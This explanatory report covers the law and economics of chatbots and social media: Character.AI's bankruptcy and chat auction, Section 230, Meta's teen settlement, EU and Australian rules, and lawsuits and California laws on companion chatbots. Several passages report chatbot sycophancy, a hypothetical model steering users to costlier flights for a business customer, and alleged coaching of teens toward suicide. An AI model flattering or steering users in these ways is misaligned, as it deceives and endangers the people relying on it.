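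Character.AI told the court that it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. The company was looking for a buyer, so it had reason to present its users as devoted. Sherwood News reported far lower figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb. American visitors to Character.AI's website came 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, or roughly 16 minutes a day. These figures exclude the phone app, whose users may well stay longer. Visitors to ChatGPT's site came 13 times a month for about six minutes each time, so Character.AI's visitors spent about six times as long in total.

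Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. But it also limited how much people could use the app, as 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* reported. Character.AI could not afford the level of engagement that social media companies spend years trying to achieve. A company that runs a social media feed would hardly limit its most devoted users.

Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families had sued the company over the deaths and injuries of teenagers. But by the company's own account, its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026), *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

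Companion apps could still be profitable. They took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, PYMNTS reports. Character.AI's total revenue peaked at about $5.3 million a month, so its share was at most about a tenth. A rival with cheaper models or higher prices might profit from the same two hours a day. Large companies such as Meta and Google can also fund a companion from their advertising revenue for as long as they like.

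### What happens to the conversations?

A failing company can also sell its users' conversations, which gives it one more reason to value long and intimate ones. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general challenged Character.AI's plan to auction its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the chats include talk of self-harm and eating disorders, and conversations with characters posing as therapists. Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. The proposed terms would not have required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete anyone's data on request. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts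 Tuesday*, reported that the bidder in a $10 million deal was a company formed the day before it bid.

The outcome was less alarming than the plan. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The new owner will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner intends to keep the app running. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

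The reports that users' chats were for sale are accurate, but the chats were part of a working business. The price was about $1.50 per American account, which also covered the brand, the apps and the AI models. People who had confided in a character under one company's privacy policy had little say in who would hold their chats next.

### What pushes the other way?

Business customers give chatbot companies a reason to limit flattery. A law firm that pays for contract summaries loses money if the chatbot agrees with a lawyer's misreading, and it can test several products before choosing one. But a business customer's interests aren't always those of the person typing. In the Mumbai experiment, the customer would be the travel site, which would have paid for a model that recommended the expensive flight. Developers can also give their business and consumer products different instructions,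 so an accurate business product doesn't guarantee an accurate consumer one.

Published rules of behaviour give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update. The update broke that rule because no launch test checked for sycophancy. Because the rule was public, OpenAI could hardly claim afterwards that the flattery was a matter of taste. The Model Spec is still an advance on Facebook, which published no comparable standard for how much anger its feed should contain.

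Bad publicity worked quickly in the GPT-4o case, and it has also affected companion apps. When Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, it was under pressure from regulators and from families who had described what happened to their children (Fortune, 2025). But publicity depends on people noticing a problem and being able to show it to others, which is easier with a screenshot of a bizarre compliment than with a slow increase in dependence.

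Switching between chatbots is easier than switching between social networks was. Someone who leaves Facebook leaves her friends behind, whereas a ChatGPT user can ask a rival chatbot the same question. A company can therefore lose users when its chatbot gives wrong answers, if they notice. But easy switching may encourage flattery, because users who dislike being corrected can leave too. 404 Media reported that Character.AI's users complained about frustrating guardrails as well as advertisements, so making a product safer can also drive people away.

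Memory may gradually make leaving harder. Many chatbots now keep details from earlier conversations. After two years, a chatbot might have stored a person's medical history, her children's names and how she likes her emails written. If she switched to a rival, she would have to provide all this again unless she could take the record with her. Users of companion chatbots would lose more, because the shared past is much of the relationship. When Character.AI announced the sale, it stressed that users would keep their characters and chat histories "without interruption".

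Memory may also encourage flattery. OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. A chatbot with a record of a user's opinions has more to agree with, and the more a user has told it, the more they would lose by switching to one that disagrees.

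## Why did the law take so long to reach the platforms?

Facebook was 22 years old when its parent company accepted court-enforced limits on teenagers' use of it across most of the United States. For most of that time, executives who wanted to keep a harmful design could assume a large penalty was unlikely, because American law shielded platforms from claims over what their users posted, lawmakers could not ban most false statements, and people who said a platform had injured them had to prove that it caused the injury.

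European and Australian legislators had more freedom to act, but they started late. They too have so far done more to protect children than to reduce misinformation.

### Section 230

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, had escaped liability in a similar case. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protects services that remove material in good faith.

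Someone defamed in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, but if the same letter appears on Facebook, she can sue the writer but not Facebook. This immunity has exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright, but none for misinformation.

Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, and judges have disagreed about whether it covers posts that a platform's software recommends. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that it covered Facebook's recommendations of posts by Hamas. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, but it sent the case back without ruling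 on Section 230.

### False speech and government pressure

Repealing Section 230 would not have made misinformation illegal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and it rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. Governments can punish some falsehoods, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but a post claiming that vaccines cause autism is usually none of these.

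The First Amendment also protects at least some ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, much like a newspaper editor's. But the majority did not decide whether this applies to software that responds only to how users behave, which fairly describes much engagement-based ranking.

Officials can also ask platforms to remove posts without passing a law, and *Murthy v. Missouri* concerned when such requests become censorship. During the pandemic, White House and health officials repeatedly urged Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to take down false claims about vaccines. In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that this pressure had led the companies to remove lawful posts. A federal judge largely agreed in July 2023 and restricted much of the government's contact with platforms.

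The Supreme Court threw out that order in June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the removals, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one plaintiff had shown this and that the officials had probably violated her right to free speech. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the right to free speech. Officials could still persuade platforms but not coerce them, and they had little new guidance on the difference.

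The case probably made platforms more cautious even though the government won. A company that removed false posts after a call from the White House risked being accused of helping to censor people, while Section 230 protected it if it left the posts up.

### Proving an injury

A user who sues over an injury generally has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to it. Some American courts apply a rule of thumb to evidence from population studies. If people exposed to something have *R* times the usual risk of an illness, then the chance that the exposure caused any one exposed person's illness is roughly

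(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

In the British survey that Haidt's supporters cite, the heaviest users of social media were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression as light users. That puts the probability that social media caused a heavy user's symptoms at (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50%, which just fails the test of "more likely than not". Among girls the ratio was 2.65, which gives 62% and passes. But this calculation is valid only if social media caused the whole difference, and researchers have never agreed that it did.

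A plaintiff can add evidence about herself, such as medical records, messages and the date her symptoms began, so a jury doesn't have to decide whether social media harmed a generation. Someone who refused a vaccine after seeing misleading posts would have a much harder case, because she may have seen dozens of them from dozens of people and heard the same claims from friends. If false posts make an election more bitter, no single voter has an injury to take to court.

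### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing companies over the design of their products. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the parents said that many users believed it would reward them for driving faster than 100 miles an hour. In 2021, a federal appeals court in California let the case go ahead because the parents were accusing Snap of designing a dangerous product, and that claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

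Lawyers for young users made the same kind of argument about endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks. In the first big test, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent on 25 March 2026 for designing platforms harmful to young people. It awarded a combined $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (Rozen and Knauth, 2026).

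Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, but the Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers on both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. In May, Rozen and Knauth counted more than 3,300 such lawsuits in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If each of the 3,300 state cases ended in a $6 million award, the total would be about $20 billion. Many would fail or settle for less, but after March the companies could no longer assume that juries would reject the theory. In May, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district of about 1,600 students that had sought over $60 million. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled.

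Defenders of the companies say that design and content can't be separated, because nobody would scroll for hours through a feed of blank pages. That is a good objection to some of the claims but a poor one to claims about notifications, since a notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it links to. Claims about recommendation are the hardest to judge, because they concern both how the software works and what it shows.

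### The states' case

On 24 October 2023, 33 states filed a joint complaint against Meta in federal court in California, and other states sued in their own courts, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Joins Lawsuit Against Meta For Harming Youth Mental Health* (2023). They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use and misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

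These claims avoided much of the problem of proof. To show that a company deceived consumers, a state can rely on what the company knew and what it told the public. It doesn't have to show that Instagram caused a particular girl's depression. A COPPA claim is simpler still, because the violation is collecting data without consent.

Meta tried to have the claims dismissed under Section 230 and appealed when that failed. The appeals court said it had no jurisdiction to hear the appeal at that stage, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that in June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a trial was needed on deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its under-13 users.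 She also found that, if COPPA applied to Meta, the company had not met the law's notice and consent requirements.

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Lawyers expected it to last through October, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), but Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified. EPIC notes that a court had entered a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta earlier that month in a separate case brought by New Mexico.

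Gonzalez Rogers approved the federal judgment the same day, after questioning the lawyers about its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Under the legal test in the parties' joint motion (published by the Oregon Department of Justice, 2026), she had to find the deal fair, reasonable and consistent with law and public policy. She did not have to find that Meta had done anything wrong, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

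### What Meta agreed to

The terms below apply to users under 18 and come from summaries by JURIST, EPIC and the California Attorney General (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

| Subject | Requirement | Can it be changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | Only a parent can lift it; falls to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms |
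| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Only a parent can lift it; becomes 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals agree |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | On by default |
| Appearance | Like counts hidden; no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | The ban on filters is fixed |
| Feed | Meta must offer a feed without personalised ranking, and a way to stop autoplay | Off unless the teenager or a parent chooses it |
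| Age | Meta must detect under-18s and remove under-13s, with outside audits | Fixed |

Most of the obligations last ten years. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years and report to a committee of state attorneys general, with public summaries. The courts can enforce or modify the terms. Individuals can't sue Meta for breaking them, but they and the school districts keep their own claims.

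News reports gave the total as about $17 billion or about $18 billion, depending on whether they included Texas. The main group of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled for up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

Neither figure is guaranteed. The main group will receive at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and the other $5 billion depends on Meta's rivals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Meta puts the conditional sum at $5.3 billion, or 30% of the settlement. The extra $0.3 billion is probably 30% of the $1 billion for Texas.

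IAPP reports that for that sum to be released in full, YouTube and TikTok must each introduce a one-hour limit, a night mode and age checks, and each make a matching payment. Half of the money depends on each company. Neither has much reason to volunteer, because it would have to pay and teenagers would spend less time on its platform. They would be more likely to agree if they were facing a trial of their own.

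### Objections to the settlement

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and the first witness at the trial, called the deal a "significant milestone" but said it had "a big problem" because it let Meta define harm. He compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), he was more positive about the age checks, which have measurable goals and independent testing.

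Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, was disappointed that the settlement leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. Few teenagers are likely to look for a setting that makes Instagram less entertaining. Parents can impose the setting, but ABC News reports that the states' lawyer had questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about how few people used its optional controls. EPIC says many of the terms overlap with features Meta already claimed to offer. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also thought the deal was weak, according to Fortune (2026).

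*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some lawyers objected from the opposite side, arguing that several of the restrictions would have been unconstitutional if a legislature or judge had imposed them. Teenagers have free-speech rights too, and a two-hour limit restricts what they can read and say. Meta was free to accept the terms, and because it did, no appeals court will decide in this case whether the states could have imposed them. Similar questions are reaching appeals courts through other lawsuits, such as *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), in which an appeals court reviewed a California law on personalised feeds and like counts for minors.

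The two sets of objections are connected. The terms that apply by default deal mostly with time, notifications and age, which have little to do with what any post says. The recommendation system, which Béjar and Golin most want to change, decides which posts people see, so restricting it raises a harder First Amendment question. The states might have struggled to win such a restriction at trial and keep it on appeal.

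### The European route

European Union lawmakers didn't have to work around an equivalent of the First Amendment, though EU law also protects free expression. The Digital Services Act does not ban misinformation. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to manage "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and minors. The process has five steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of its own service each year, including those that its recommender system creates.
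2. It takes reasonable measures to reduce them.
3. An outside auditor checks its work.
4. If the European Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings and may issue preliminary findings, to which the company can reply.
5. The Commission either accepts binding commitments or makes a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the Act's duties began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). This was the first fine under the Act, five years after the proposal.

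| Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fined €120 million |
| Temu, a shopping site | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products | Fined €200 million |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions | Binding commitments, due within four months |
| Meta | Under-13s, addictive design and scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |
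| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |

Neither fine was for spreading misinformation or harming children. The Temu fine is more relevant to feeds because it shows that the Commission will punish a superficial risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, according to Sarah K's article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). The Commission has similarly accused Meta of ignoring outside evidence on how many under-13s use its apps.

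The scam advertisement case against Meta shows how little a company's own risk assessments can achieve without enforcement. Meta's annual assessments had identified the danger from these advertisements, but it remained largely unchanged across the first four, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and provisionally found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to deal properly with the advertisements, which had appeared billions of times on EU users' screens. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and warn banks about suspicious content.

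The Commission has never imposed a fine close to the maximum under this law, which is six per cent of a company's annual revenue. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, roughly what it guaranteed the main group of American states, though Meta has ten years to pay the states.

### Age limits

Australia's parliament avoided most of these arguments by setting an age limit, which does not require anyone to prove that a particular feature injured a particular child or to decide which videos are harmful. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and the ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children out face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

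So far the age limit has been much harder to enforce than to pass. Most of the under-16s in the University of Newcastle's survey were still using restricted platforms three months after it took effect, so it is too early to judge how it affects their mental health.

The United States has had a kind of age limit since COPPA took effect in 2000. But the law applies to general-audience services only when they know that a user is under 13, so they had a reason not to find out. Béjar testified that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. The settlement is meant to reverse this incentive by setting targets for detecting children. When Meta removes a child under 13, it will also check the ages of the child's friends.

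American states that tried to go further have again faced First Amendment challenges. In August 2025, the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a lawsuit against it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

The length of the delay depends heavily on when one starts counting.

| Constraint | Counting from | Time taken |
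|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement, August 2026 | Facebook's launch, February 2004 | 22 years 6 months |
| | Haugen's leak, September 2021 | 4 years 11 months |
| | The states' lawsuit, October 2023 | 2 years 10 months |
| First EU fine, December 2025 | The Commission's proposal, December 2020 | 5 years |
| Australian age limit, December 2025 | The bill, November 2024 | 1 year 1 month |

Most of the 22 years passed before the states brought the case that ended in the settlement. Meta then settled in less than three years, which is fairly quick for a lawsuit of this size. The Australian figure is so low partly because the government began with a simple rule and left the companies to work out how to apply it.

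### Why children came before misinformation

The evidence of harm to teenagers was hardly stronger than the evidence on misinformation, so it can't explain why legal action over teenagers came first. Existing law made more difference. Injured children could sue as individuals, and states could use ordinary consumer-protection law and a privacy statute that already covered under-13s. Courts also accept some restrictions for children that they would reject for adults. A state that wanted to penalise Facebook for spreading false claims about vaccines would have had to overcome both Section 230 and the constitutional protection for false speech.

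Politics had the same effect. Republican and Democratic attorneys general both signed the Meta settlement, but they could not have agreed on misinformation, because two of the states that joined, Missouri and Louisiana, had brought the *Murthy* case to stop federal officials from asking platforms to remove it.

The European Union's experience shows that American law is only part of the explanation. The Commission can treat disinformation as a systemic risk and has issued guidelines on protecting elections, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. But the Commission's most prominent findings of 2026 were about children, addictive design and fraud. To punish a platform for political misinformation, it would have to decide how much is too much and defend that limit against accusations of censorship. Scam advertisements are also false content,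 but their victims can show how much money they lost.

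## Is the law moving faster for chatbots?

American law reached chatbots much sooner after their launch than it reached social media. In January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, California's first law on companion chatbots took effect and two companies settled the country's first lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. But most of the new rules protect only children, and many have yet to take effect.

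### When to start the clock

The table gives comparable dates for platforms and chatbots.

| Milestone | Platforms | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Facebook, 2004 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| A teenager's death that became widely known | Molly Russell, 2017 | Sewell Setzer III, 2024 |
| First major lawsuits over harm to young users | About 2022 | 2024 |
| California law written for the product | 2024 | 2025 |
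| First verdict or major settlement | March 2026 | January 2026 |
| Accounts with special protections for teenagers | Instagram, 2024 | ChatGPT, August 2026 |

Some of these dates are debatable. People had complained about children's safety on social media long before 2017, and Snapchat's maker faced a lawsuit over its speed filter before the main wave of cases. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) dates the start of that wave to around 2022.

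The Associated Press compared how long Meta and OpenAI took to introduce teen accounts, counting from Meta's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and from ChatGPT's launch, which makes OpenAI look three times as fast. Other starting points give different answers (the table subtracts one calendar year from another).

| Counting from | Until Instagram's teen accounts | Until ChatGPT's teen accounts |
|---|---|---|
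| Purchase or launch | 12 years | 4 years |
| The widely known death | 7 years | 2 years |
| The first major lawsuits | 2 years | 2 years |

Lawyers sued chatbot companies much earlier in the product's life than they sued social media companies, but after the first lawsuits, the chatbot companies took about as long to respond.

The lawyers were quick partly because they had experience suing social media companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue platforms, helped file the first chatbot death case in October 2024, according to the lawyers' petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). ABC News carried a similar suggestion that AI companies have added safeguards sooner, perhaps because of the growing scrutiny of social media.

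The law also looks faster when measured in years than when measured against how quickly chatbots spread. By August 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and California's chatbot law was still four months from taking effect.

### Why liability may come sooner

Section 230 shields platforms from claims over what their users post, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, Reason reports. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

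Immunity would also hurt victims more with chatbots than with social media. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it, but if ChatGPT invents the claim and OpenAI is immune, the victim has nobody to sue, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out.

The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI, but notes that lower courts have differed. A federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that Section 230 might not protect the use of AI to improve advertisements. All three cases concerned platforms that used AI on other people's material, which differs from a chatbot's own answers.

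As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, according to Fortune (2025). Companies may prefer to leave the question open. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI won the resulting defamation case by arguing that nobody could reasonably read the output as a statement of fact, and it did not invoke Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a ruling against immunity when it could win on other grounds.

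Even without immunity, a company can argue that its chatbot did not cause the injury. The chat log should make causation easier to judge than it was for social media feeds, but it can support either side.

### The lawsuits so far

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

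The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the case. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway found that they had not shown this at that early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). She let most of the claims go ahead but did not decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

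AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* overstates the ruling by saying that the judge rejected the free-speech defence entirely. It reports that the companies settled Garcia's case and four related suits in January 2026 and committed to new safety features for minors. The settlement spared the families a long trial and appeal, but it also meant that no higher court would decide the free-speech question in this case.

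The cases against OpenAI are more numerous and less advanced. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the day they sued.

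OpenAI's defence relies on the chat log. The company says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Even if both points are true, the company could still be partly responsible. A jury would have to consider what else the chatbot told him and whether a safer design would have made a difference.

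In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to create dependence through features such as memory, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy. Handling the cases together avoids duplicate work and conflicting rulings, but it can slow the earliest ones. OpenAI supported the plan, and the Raines' side opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over.

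By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed another three cases in October. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern users who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

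Other cases test how far a company's responsibility extends. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A North Carolina couple are suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop. They say it coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

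The early rulings mostly decide whether and where a case may continue. They do not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

### What the new laws require

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that both laws cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so they probably apply to some general assistants as well as companion apps.

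| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties only if the company knows that a user is a minor | The company must determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor |
| Self-harm | A protocol for responding to it | If a child is in imminent danger, the company must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line |
| Time | A reminder every three hours to take a break | Time limits for minors |
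| Design | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for known minors | Memory between conversations and push notifications off by default for children |

Under Adam's Law, companies that let children use their chatbots must also assess the risks before releasing a new one, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. A company that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids most of these duties.

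The rule on age is the biggest change. Under SB 243, a company had fewer duties if it did not know that a user was 15, which gave it a reason not to find out. American privacy law gave social media platforms the same incentive. Adam's Law instead gives a company more duties when it does not know a user's age. Companies will usually get a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system, but they will need another method for people who use a web browser, such as facial analysis or an identity document. California's draft regulations would not let companies simply ask users how old they are.

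Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for all publicly available conversational AI services, including those that aren't companion chatbots. Many other state laws still protect minors only once the company knows, or has reason to know, their age. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). That number shows how much interest there is, but bills that don't pass give minors no legal protection.

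### Washington and Brussels

The federal government has done less to protect chatbot users. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the risks to children. Such orders do not require companies to add safeguards. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a bill that would let parents set time limits and switch off notifications.

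President Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 to override state AI laws in favour of a national approach. Carozza and Nossel (2025) pointed out in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that nobody had yet specified that approach. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government needs a court or Congress to override it. By May 2026 the Justice Department was challenging Colorado's general AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In the order, Trump told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, which may help explain why California kept passing them.

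The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. It also bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely child to keep talking, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm.

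The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk so far apply to ChatGPT mainly through its search function, and companion apps can be far too small to be covered. Character.AI's worldwide user count was well below the law's threshold, which counts only users in the EU. Yet Character.AI's users were probably more attached to their chatbots than people who use ChatGPT for search.

### Can legislators act too soon?

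Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, accepts that children's suicides show a clear need for rules on chatbots. But Ambrose thinks legislators are copying rules that failed on social media, such as age checks and bans, and that these would cut children off from useful tools without dealing with the dangers. Age checks also force companies to collect more personal information, and differing state laws complicate compliance.

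An example with invented numbers shows how age estimation can burden adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its age-estimation software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would identify 95,000 minors and miss 5,000, but it would also mistake 45,000 adults for minors. Nearly a third of the people it restricted would be adults, who would have to provide an identity document or accept a chatbot designed for children.

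ITIF would prefer a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a child's phone. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and adults would not have to prove their age. Adam's Law also relies on a signal from the phone, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But the flag is optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never set it.

The main weakness of relying on parents is that they "can't compete with the algorithms", as Newsom said when he signed California's laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Few people use Instagram's optional controls, which supports that view to some extent.

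Advocates of early action also argue that waiting puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that with social media "we had it all backwards", because companies released a product to everyone and only then learned whether it was harmful. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, agrees that chatbots should be safe by design, but wants strong privacy law and large penalties for injuring children in the meantime. Penalties avoid one of ITIF's objections because they let companies decide how to prevent the injury.

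Some early rules may well be mistakes. Switching off memory for children should make a companion chatbot less absorbing, but a chatbot that has no record of earlier conversations may fail to detect signs of a crisis that build up slowly. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

A mistake matters less if legislators can correct it quickly. California replaced SB 243's rules for minors after eight months. That speed is encouraging, but it was too soon to know how well the rules had worked. Age checks are harder to undo, because a company can't easily take back an identity document that has leaked. On balance, the case for acting early is strongest for rules about how a chatbot responds to a child in crisis, and weakest for rules that make every adult prove their age.

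### Passed, enforced or already in the product

A law can take a long time to affect the product, if it ever does. Most of Adam's Law will not apply until ten months after Newsom signed it. Companies can also challenge a law before it has any effect. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

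Chatbot companies have been more cooperative than social media companies. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. The company had introduced its own teen accounts the month before, so the law would be less of a burden on it than on a rival that had done nothing.

Several of the changes that users can already see came before the law required them.

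- **August 2025.** OpenAI announced plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued.
- **Late 2025.** Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, before SB 243 took effect.
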